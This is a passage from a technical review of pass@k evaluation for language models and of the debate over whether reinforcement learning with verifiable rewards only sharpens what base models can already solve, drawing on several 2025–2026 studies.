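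Dang and colleagues found that pass@k can fall before any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the small open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with worked solutions, for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Gemma's probability of solving each GSM8K problem moved towards 0 or 1. The model had settled on one answer to each problem, right for some and wrong for others, and often on a single line of reasoning.

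They calculated pass@k with the shortcut formula from 100 samples per problem. For a problem with p = 0.02, the shortcut gives 0.43 on average at k = 32, but the true value is 0.48. The error disappears when p is 0 or 1, so it probably lowered the scores of early, less polarized checkpoints more than those of later ones. If so, the true fall was somewhat larger than they reported.

Pass@k does not always fall during fine-tuning. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a broad set of reasoning examples, its pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME24 kept rising, though more slowly than before, even as its answers became less diverse. A model can therefore lose diversity before it loses coverage, or without losing coverage at all.

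Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 further in the small Qwen model but did not reliably restore pass@k at larger k, which could keep falling. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, the workshop version of the work, reports that pass@k at larger k did not recover. Yue and colleagues object that this result comes from one very small model on GSM8K. Dang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with several equally good options and one bad one, that training without a KL penalty leaves the model choosing only one of the good options. With the penalty, the good options keep their original proportions, as the formula for the optimum of preference training also implies.

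Averaging the weights of an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint produced a model that could beat the late checkpoint on pass@1 and the early one on pass@k. Raising the temperature also increased pass@k, but it lowered accuracy and never matched the averaged model. Since the average includes weights from before the collapse, its success doesn't show that the late checkpoint could still have produced the missing solutions on its own.

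### Lucky guesses

Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer. On AIME that answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), one test set of probability questions has only 30 different answers. The instruction-tuned model used as the starting point solved every question within 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve 97% of them within 100 attempts.

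Guessing can make two curves cross even when neither model has lost any real ability. A model whose guesses vary will sometimes hit the right answer, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer never will. This is less of a problem with programming tests, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues checked how often correct answers in their own data came from unsound reasoning. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. On the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems (they set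 aside one unclear case) and the trained model to four of six. The GSM8K result is good evidence that most of the rare successes there were real. The AIME24 sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Requiring sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Their alternative to pass@k, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. (This group is different from the one behind *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.)

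Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of its attempts, and its reasoning is sound in one-tenth of those. Its pass@100 is nearly 1, but only 1% of its attempts have both a correct answer and sound reasoning, so its CoT-Pass@100 is 0.63.

They also explain why training on final answers might improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, sound attempts tend to receive above-average rewards, and training makes them more likely. This could raise CoT-Pass@k while ordinary pass@k stays level, because pass@k already counted the base model's lucky answers as correct. They report gains in CoT-Pass@k at every k they tested, up to 1,024, and use these gains to dispute the claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve.

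CoT-Pass@k depends on a judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose verdicts Wen, Liu and colleagues checked partly by hand. The judge's errors matter more as k grows, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. If a model guesses the right answer 5% of the time, always with flawed reasoning, and the judge accepts 2% of those solutions, the measured success rate is 0.1% per attempt. CoT-Pass@1024 would then be 64% on problems the model cannot properly solve. A judge that wrongly rejects unusual but valid reasoning would lower the score instead.

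### Requiring reliability

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, a measure that needs no judge. It is the share of problems on which the model's success probability is at least τ. A low τ shows how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and a high τ shows how many it solves reliably.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@1, or accuracy, is the area under the Cover@τ curve. The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.004 at k = 256. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model ever solves a problem, rather than how often.

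The full curve shows differences that the average does not. In the polarization example, both models have 50% accuracy. The one that solves every problem half the time has the higher pass@k for every k above 1, but it covers no problems at thresholds above 0.5, where the other still covers half. Dragoi and colleagues found a milder version of this between two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, which both reached about 18% accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics problems. GRPO covered more problems at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%), and GSPO covered more at 0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%).

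If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So when the pass@k curves cross, the trained model must cover fewer problems than the base model at some threshold. Cover@τ also shows how reliable the lost successes were.

High thresholds are a poor way to look for narrowing. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at a threshold of 0.01, one at 0.2 and none at 0.8. The trained model covers one problem at each of these thresholds. A tester who looked only at 0.8 would see only an improvement. A threshold also can't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution that the model finds 1% of the time, though the sound solution is valuable to anyone with a checker and enough compute.

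### Sampling settings and prompts

The best temperature depends on k. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes samples more varied, which lowers their average quality but raises the chance that at least one is correct. Comparing checkpoints at a single temperature can therefore favour one of them, particularly if training has changed how sensitive the model is to temperature.

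Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model changed little, and they chose 0.6 for both. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its token-level entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but did not close the gap with the base model, so lower entropy alone could not explain the gap. A stricter comparison would choose the best temperature for each checkpoint at each k on separate problems, so that the choice doesn't inflate the test scores.

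Prompt format mostly affects pass@k at small k. Suppose a base model solves a problem 30% of the time, but the checker cannot parse half its answers. The measured success rate drops to 15%, which halves pass@1, but pass@32 is still above 99%. Training that only taught the model the required format would double pass@1 and barely change pass@32. When a base model's curve starts low and rises steeply, formatting errors may be part of the reason.

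Yue and colleagues gave both checkpoints the prompt used in reinforcement learning, without worked examples. The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but they still produced some correct ones when given enough attempts. Worked examples would probably have improved the base models' accuracy at k = 1, but could also have supplied reasoning the models would not have produced unaided.

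### Contaminated and saturated test sets

If a test problem appeared in the pretraining data, the base model may remember its answer. Even if it recalls the answer in only 1% of samples, it will probably get credit for the problem at k = 100. If later training suppressed that memory, pass@k would fall even though the model had lost no reasoning ability. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because public code repositories already contained solutions to many programming contests. For the same reason, Dragoi and colleagues used mathematics problems generated by programs. Neither approach protects a test indefinitely, since a published problem can end up in the next model's training data.

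A test can also be too easy to show a difference. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues measured pass@256 for a base model and for versions trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms. All seven scores were between 96.2% and 97.4%, a range of six problems. The models' coverage may still differ on harder mathematics, where scores have more room to rise or fall.

### Statistical alternatives

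In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) object mainly to the noise in pass@k. They start by treating every success probability for a problem as equally plausible, then update on the samples. After c correct answers out of n, the estimated probability is (c + 1)/(n + 2). They average the estimates over problems, attach a credible interval (a range that probably contains the true value), and call one model better only if the two models' intervals don't overlap.

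On two sets of competition problems, this method needed an average of 44 and 27 samples per problem before its ranking of eleven models settled, while pass@k needed about 70 and 49. But the reference ranking was the method's own after 80 samples, which is the same as ranking the models by average accuracy. Pass@k may rank them differently because it measures something other than average accuracy. Ranking by accuracy would also not show the crossing in the two-problem example, because the trained model's accuracy is higher.

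Applying the same approach to pass@k causes a different problem. If none of 256 answers to a problem is correct, the uniform starting assumption implies a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 256 attempts. Most of that figure comes from the assumption, since the samples contain no successes. Hariri and colleagues suggest that a related model's data could supply a better starting assumption, such as using a base model's data when testing its fine-tuned version. That would make narrowing harder to detect, because it pulls the two checkpoints' estimates together.

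Another option is to extrapolate pass@k to values of k that would take too much compute to sample. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta-binomial model, which assumes that success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the parameters from the observed numbers of correct answers, then uses them to predict pass@k at a larger k. The paper also allocates samples across problems dynamically, and tests the predictions at k = 1,000 on simulated sets of 64 and 128 problems.

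If success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls as a power of k. With an exponent of -0.5, quadrupling k halves that share, so a pass@256 of 90% predicts about 95% at k = 1,024 and 97.5% at k = 4,096. The fit can estimate how much more sampling a trained model might need, but it assumes that every problem is solvable. The distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted curve always approaches 100%.

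### Training directly on pass@k

If pass@k measures something developers want to keep, they could try using it as the reward. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues against this by comparing gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's weights. For a single problem with success probability p,

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of pass@1

For any one problem, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction and differ only in size. The pass@k gradient is larger or smaller by a factor of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. At k = 10, this factor is about 9 when p is 0.01 and about 0.02 when p is 0.5, so training on pass@10 would put much more weight on problems the model rarely solves.

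Yu identifies problems when p is very low and when it is very high. When p is 0.01, ten samples contain no correct answer 90% of the time, and in those cases training has nothing to reinforce, whatever the multiplier. When the model already solves a problem reliably, the multiplier is nearly zero, so training puts little pressure on the model to find a second solution. If an undiscovered solution has probability ε, it appears among k samples with probability at most about kε, and training meanwhile strengthens the solution the model already produces.

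The first objection applies equally to ordinary training on pass@1, where the model also learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Yu's conclusion that the two objectives have gradients in the same direction holds for each problem separately, but not necessarily for a whole training set. All the problems share the same model parameters, so giving hard problems more weight can change the direction of the combined gradient. Yu cites two groups that have developed training methods based on pass@k, but doesn't show that those methods can't work.

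Yu still recommends pass@k as a diagnostic. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that the model can find solutions but rarely does. It is less safe to infer from a small gap between the two scores that the model has narrowed, because the gap also closes when a model becomes accurate. Training on pass@k would also make it a less useful diagnostic, because a later rise in pass@k on similar problems might only mean that the model had learned to score well on it.

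### Counting distinct answers without a key

When no answer key exists, a tester can count the different final answers among k samples. Dang and colleagues used a version of this, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, and it fell along with pass@k in their fine-tuning runs. If answer a has probability q_a, the expected number of distinct answers is

Σ [1 − (1 − q_a)^k]

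summed over all possible answers. Each term has the same form as pass@k. Pass@k keeps only the term for the correct answer, and without a key the tester cannot tell which term that is.

The number of distinct answers in a set of samples can fall by a similar amount whether training teaches the model to solve a problem or removes its chance of solving it. If a base model is right 30% of the time on one problem and spreads the rest evenly over 14 wrong answers, 16 samples would contain about 8.8 distinct answers on average. If training raises the correct answer to 90% and leaves two wrong answers at 5% each, the count drops to about 2.1. On a second problem, a base model that is right 2% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 14 wrong answers would give a count of about 9.9. If training puts 90% on one wrong answer and 5% on each of two others, the model can no longer solve the problem,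 and the count again drops to about 2.1.

If all the samples for a problem give the same answer, drawing more than one gained nothing, and we can tell this without an answer key. Dang and colleagues estimated how much such repetition lowers pass@k on GSM8K. With ordinary sampling, their best Gemma checkpoint had a pass@2 of 0.57. Submitting the model's two most probable distinct answers instead would have given 0.76. For four attempts, the figures were 0.67 and 0.83.

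Distinct final answers are easiest to count when they are short and have a standard form. The checker must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and the count ignores different methods that reach the same result. GSM8K solutions consist of simple arithmetic steps, so Dang and colleagues could also count distinct sequences of operations, and they found fewer as training went on. Programs and proofs have no standard form, so almost any two will differ in their text. Deciding whether they differ in substance requires the embeddings or clusters that diversity measures already use.

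## Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can do

When a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, it is fair to ask what the training taught. Many researchers conclude that RLVR only sharpens a model: solutions it already had become more likely, and no new ones appear. Their argument has two premises:

1. Given enough attempts, the base model solves more problems than the trained model.
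2. The trained model's solutions are already probable under the base model.

They conclude that training has not extended what the model can reach.

The first premise doesn't establish this by itself. Pass@k is an average over problems, so a model that learns to solve 40 problems but forgets 150 others gets a lower score. The second premise is supposed to rule out such hidden gains, but it is harder to test. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so someone has to decide how small a probability counts as out of reach.

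### The evidence for a crossing

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that used problems from GSM8K and MATH and the algorithm GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Yue's team sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks.

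On every benchmark, the trained models scored higher than their base models at k = 1 but lower at larger k. On Minerva, which has 272 university-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. Two other trained models known for strong results on AIME24, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on that benchmark but also fell behind as k increased.

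The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images. Programming is the more persuasive test because lucky guesses matter less there. But reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable on such tasks, so in both areas the comparison started from models that had already had some post-training. The results therefore concern RLVR's effect on tuned models.

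Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a block of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That one problem could easily be chance, but comparing totals would have missed it, so totals alone can't settle whether training added anything.

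Their controlled experiments support a more qualified conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. The table shows the GRPO run.

| Training steps | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
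| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 15 points, while pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. In a comparison of six algorithms, which uses the step-150 figures for GRPO, three of the other five scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the held-out problems. The first premise therefore describes long training better than short training, at least at k = 256.

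Adding a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This gives some support to the suggestion by Karouzos and colleagues that dropping the penalty helps preserve diversity. Drawing 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 improved pass@128, but that run stopped after 220 steps, so some of the improvement may be due to shorter training.

### Whether the solutions were already probable

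For the second premise, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. They chose two AIME24 problems at random, generated sixteen answers to each with the base model and sixteen with the trained one, and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests they were fairly typical of what the base model generates.

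Two problems are a small sample. More importantly, an answer's low perplexity does not mean that the model will ever produce it, because a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Pass@k depends on the combined probability of all correct answers, which perplexity does not measure.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a single unlikely step on which a solution depends. Suppose the base model gives one essential token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other 999 tokens are routine. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%. Yet the base model would produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts, and a top-p of 0.95 would usually exclude it. The perplexity test therefore shows that the two models write in similar ways, but not that the base model can reach the same solutions in a realistic number of attempts.

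Sampled solutions, such as the hand-checked ones from GSM8K and AIME24, are better evidence. Yue and his co-authors also checked solutions to problems with images by hand, and found that the original and trained models each had at least one sound solution to seven of eight hard problems.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests the premise by intervening on the base model. It compares the next-token probabilities of base and trained models along answers written by the trained model, and finds that they differ most at the first two tokens. When the base model continued from a suitable opening, its accuracy on MATH500 came close to the trained model's. Editing the base model's weights to make the opening more likely had a similar effect. This is strong evidence that much of the gain in pass@1 accuracy in those models came from an ability the base model already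 had. Because the results cover only pass@1, they leave open whether training also made a few harder problems solvable.

### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k tested, while the RLVR-trained version's was not. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR does not.

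The comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions differed in training data as well as method. The February 2026 revision of *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a closer comparison, with the same base model, dataset and training settings for both methods. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew 256 answers per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. Across the benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112.

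Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the training objective, but the two copies also received different information, even though they shared a dataset. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model whole solutions, whereas DAPO uses only whether the model's own attempts were right. A model that learns from its own attempts must produce a new solution by chance before training can make it more likely. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of having solutions to copy.

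Even in the run that lost more than it gained, the 48 gains made up almost a third of the changes. These gains are changes that the sharpening claim rules out, although some of them must be due to chance.

### Solutions kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues count a correct answer as reachable if the model is likely to produce it within a stated number of samples. They drew up to 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles, then sorted the problems by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither had found a correct answer. Their tests also covered science, programming, logic and factual questions.

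| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

In every row, the model lost more problems than it gained, but it kept far more than it lost or gained. Some of these changes are noise, since a problem that a model solves about once in 8,000 attempts will sometimes be solved in one set of samples and not in another, even if the model's ability hasn't changed. But noise should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 175 losses and 48 gains are much too uneven to be noise alone, but Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 23 losses and 16 gains could be.

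The table is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model than that it can never take a model beyond what its base could solve. The smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, gained 83 mathematics problems, about 10% of all those it could solve after training. Wu and colleagues conclude that discovery is rare based on the models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, where gained problems made up at most 4% of those solved. Several of those models started from distilled models, which had already learned many solutions from their teachers and so may have had less left to discover and more to lose.

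They also tracked a run that applied DAPO to a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the trained model had gained 16 problems and lost 24 after 60 steps. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. Most of the loss came late in training, as in the GRPO run above.

### Further training on problems already solved

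*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this timing. RLVR usually draws about eight answers per training problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can barely raise pass@256. It also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already samples most. Because all problems share the same weights, this can make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

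They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for twenty passes through about 7,500 problems. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3% of the total training weight. Accuracy on a separate validation set levelled off at about 72% after the fifth pass. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last fifteen passes raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

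The most informative experiment trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO normally gets no training signal from these problems, because all eight rewards are equal. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a negative reward without comparing it with the rest of the group, which shifted probability from those answers to others. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more correct answers could lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

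This is good evidence that RLVR need not reduce pass@k, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, but would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. The restricted run must have included many such problems. It may have helped mainly by making rare correct answers more common, which would still be sharpening, but on the problems where sharpening helps most.

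Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities, but that these are hidden because the model loses more abilities than it gains. Of 976 held-out problems, the base model solved 711 within 256 samples and missed 265. After twenty passes of ordinary RLVR, the trained model could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

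Many of the gains are weak by the paper's own test for sampling noise. If training did not change a problem's success probability, the only correct answer across both sets of samples would be equally likely to fall in either set. Five correct answers would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, 3 had at least five correct answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training. Counting only these cases, losses outnumber gains by more than ten to one.

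As further evidence, Chen's group notes that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. That doesn't rule out noise in the original measurement. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Later checkpoints could solve that problem repeatedly without having improved. Sampling the base model again on the 265 problems would show how many it had merely missed. The analysis also uses only one model and one training run per method.

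The overtraining account leads to practical remedies. Stopping after five passes recovered much of the lost coverage. The group's own method gives most weight to problems with few successes and skips those that the model solves in at least half of its attempts. Its pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of thirty. Accuracy still improved by 2.5 to 12.7 points. RLVR can therefore raise accuracy without making the pass@k curves cross, though on most of these benchmarks the method preserved coverage without extending it.

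*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar view using a simplified model with two kinds of answer. It recommends reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model lost, since an overall gain in accuracy can hide these losses. Its method for protecting these problems preserves coverage the base model already had, and the paper acknowledges that extending coverage further requires other means, such as distillation, search or tools.

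### A loss at the first step

Overtraining explains when the loss occurs, and Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where in the reasoning it occurs. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number with an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share of the solutions that a model found and identify those it never produced.

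They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can start with "4 ×" or with "5 −". The probability of solving the puzzle through a given opening is then a product:

P(solve through opening b) = P(choose b) × P(finish correctly, given b)

A model can stop producing a solution because it no longer generates the opening or because it can no longer complete the rest. To separate these two causes, Zhou and Li supplied the opening and let the model continue.

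They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

From step 50 to step 275, the share of solutions found fell by two-thirds. The model also lost solutions to puzzles it could still solve. At step 275, it still solved 64% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, but it reproduced only 31% of the individual solutions. In a public series of GRPO checkpoints that started from an instruction-tuned model, the fall was smaller, from 46.7% to 26.8%.

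The base model did worse than the final model at both k = 1 and k = 256. Fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format, so Zhou and Li measured the decline from step 50. Whether RLVR appears to have expanded or shrunk the range of problems the model can solve therefore depends on whether the final model is compared with the base model or with the step 50 checkpoint. Early training may have done little more than teach the model to put answers it could already find in a valid format.

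Most of the later change was in the opening, before the first operation. Along valid solutions, the average log-probability per token fell about sixteen times as much there as in the rest of the solution in the PPO run, and about eleven times as much in the GRPO run. When Zhou and Li supplied openings that the final PPO model rarely produced, the model finished within the chosen group of solutions 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8%.

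Some rise was inevitable, because supplying the opening removes the first factor from the product. Step 50 is a better comparison, since the model then finished only 11.3% of the time from the same kind of opening. Training had made it better at completing these solutions but less likely to start them. Asking the model to vary its method did not recover the lost solutions, but blending some of its later layers with those of the step-50 checkpoint raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering accuracy.

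Countdown suits this analysis unusually well because the opening determines much of what follows. Zhou and Li also found early narrowing on six mathematics benchmarks with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but on longer problems the ability to finish became a second bottleneck. Together with the experiments on opening cues, their results suggest that RLVR often changes a model's first choices much more than its later steps. That can greatly increase accuracy while leaving the model with fewer alternatives.

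### Where training extended a model's reach

The studies in favour of sharpening mostly use mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, code simulation and tables, and used it to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

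On AIME24, the pass@k curves for the smaller model and its base crossed at k = 64, while those for the larger model and its base did not cross in the sampled range. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, both trained models stayed ahead of their bases. The smaller one levelled off at around k = 32, while the larger one kept improving.

The zebra result is most likely due to the training data, which included zebra puzzles. Other Qwen models, trained with RLVR mainly on mathematics, scored about 1% or less on these puzzles, while the two Guru models scored 39% and 45%. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained models on one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only with training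 in the same domain. They infer that RLVR draws out existing knowledge in the first three domains and is more likely to teach new skills in the others. This is reasonable, though learning an unfamiliar answer format would also require examples from the same domain.

Model size is a weaker explanation for the AIME24 result, because DAPO-32B is just as large and also started from Qwen2.5, yet its base model overtook it on the same benchmark. Sampling settings may account for part of the disagreement. Cheng's group used a top-p of 0.7 for its standard evaluations, while Yue's used 0.95. A lower top-p removes more unlikely tokens, which a base model probably depends on more at large k. Cheng's group found that raising the temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k, and advises caution in treating pass@k as the limit of a model's ability.

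ProRL tested extended training with GRPO on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so that the penalty no longer tied the model to its original starting point. According to Cheng and colleagues, the trained model found new strategies that the starting model did not find even with extensive sampling, particularly in areas where the starting model had been weak.

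Wu and colleagues tested ProRL models and confirmed gains on some puzzles, including graph colouring and a one-dimensional version of the ARC pattern puzzles. They attribute some other gains to format, because the starting model was partly competent at the task but hadn't produced the layout the checker required, and others to the model learning to combine steps it could already do separately. Across all their tests, losses still exceeded gains by more than three to one. Longer training with resets can therefore help a model solve more problems on particular tasks while narrowing it overall. Without a matching run that omitted the resets, it is unclear how much they contributed.

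The clearest counterexample to the sharpening claim is an experiment by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured tape, into a small new programming language, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of problems, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The starting model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. After staged training on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100.

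The staging was essential because training with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the model almost never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct, so they switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate remained below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. If the run had been stopped at step 400, reinforcement learning would have appeared to fail on the task.

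A defender of the sharpening claim could reply that the starting model's chance of success was tiny but not zero. The model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 4,000 or one much lower. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, training that samples 768 programs per step would produce a correct one about every 130 steps. Making such rare successes more common could be called sharpening, but then sharpening would include almost any learning from a model's own attempts. If a model's reach means the problems it can solve within 128 attempts, training extended it from none of the problems to all of them.

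Partial credit also showed the model which incomplete programs were on the right track, which a pass-or-fail reward doesn't do. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Yue's results for ordinary rewards, but it does refute the general claim that reinforcement learning can't take a language model beyond what it could already do. Across a broader set of programming tasks, Sun's group found that trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution.

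### Why a crossing does not rank ability

A weaker model can have the higher curve at large k because its answers are more varied, though many accounts of this debate treat the higher curve as a sign of greater reasoning ability. On AIME24, Wu and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for ProRL. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible answers would score 99.97% with the same number of attempts.

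The guessing program is not the best mathematician of the three. The comparison doesn't show that the starting model was guessing, and the hand-checked solutions in Yue's study show that a base model's rare successes can come from valid reasoning. But at thousands of attempts, a ten-point lead on a test with short numerical answers could come as easily from more varied guesses as from better reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues found gains from reinforcement learning when they counted only sound reasoning, which also suggests that guessing could explain such a lead.

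Programming results are less open to this objection, as are the Countdown results, where a correct answer is a complete expression, but both still show narrowing. A crossing on such a test shows that the trained model has become less likely to find some solutions, which is a loss for anyone who can check hundreds of attempts. It doesn't show which model is better at working through a problem. On Countdown, for example, the final model had stopped starting some solutions but was better at finishing them.

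### When each side's result holds

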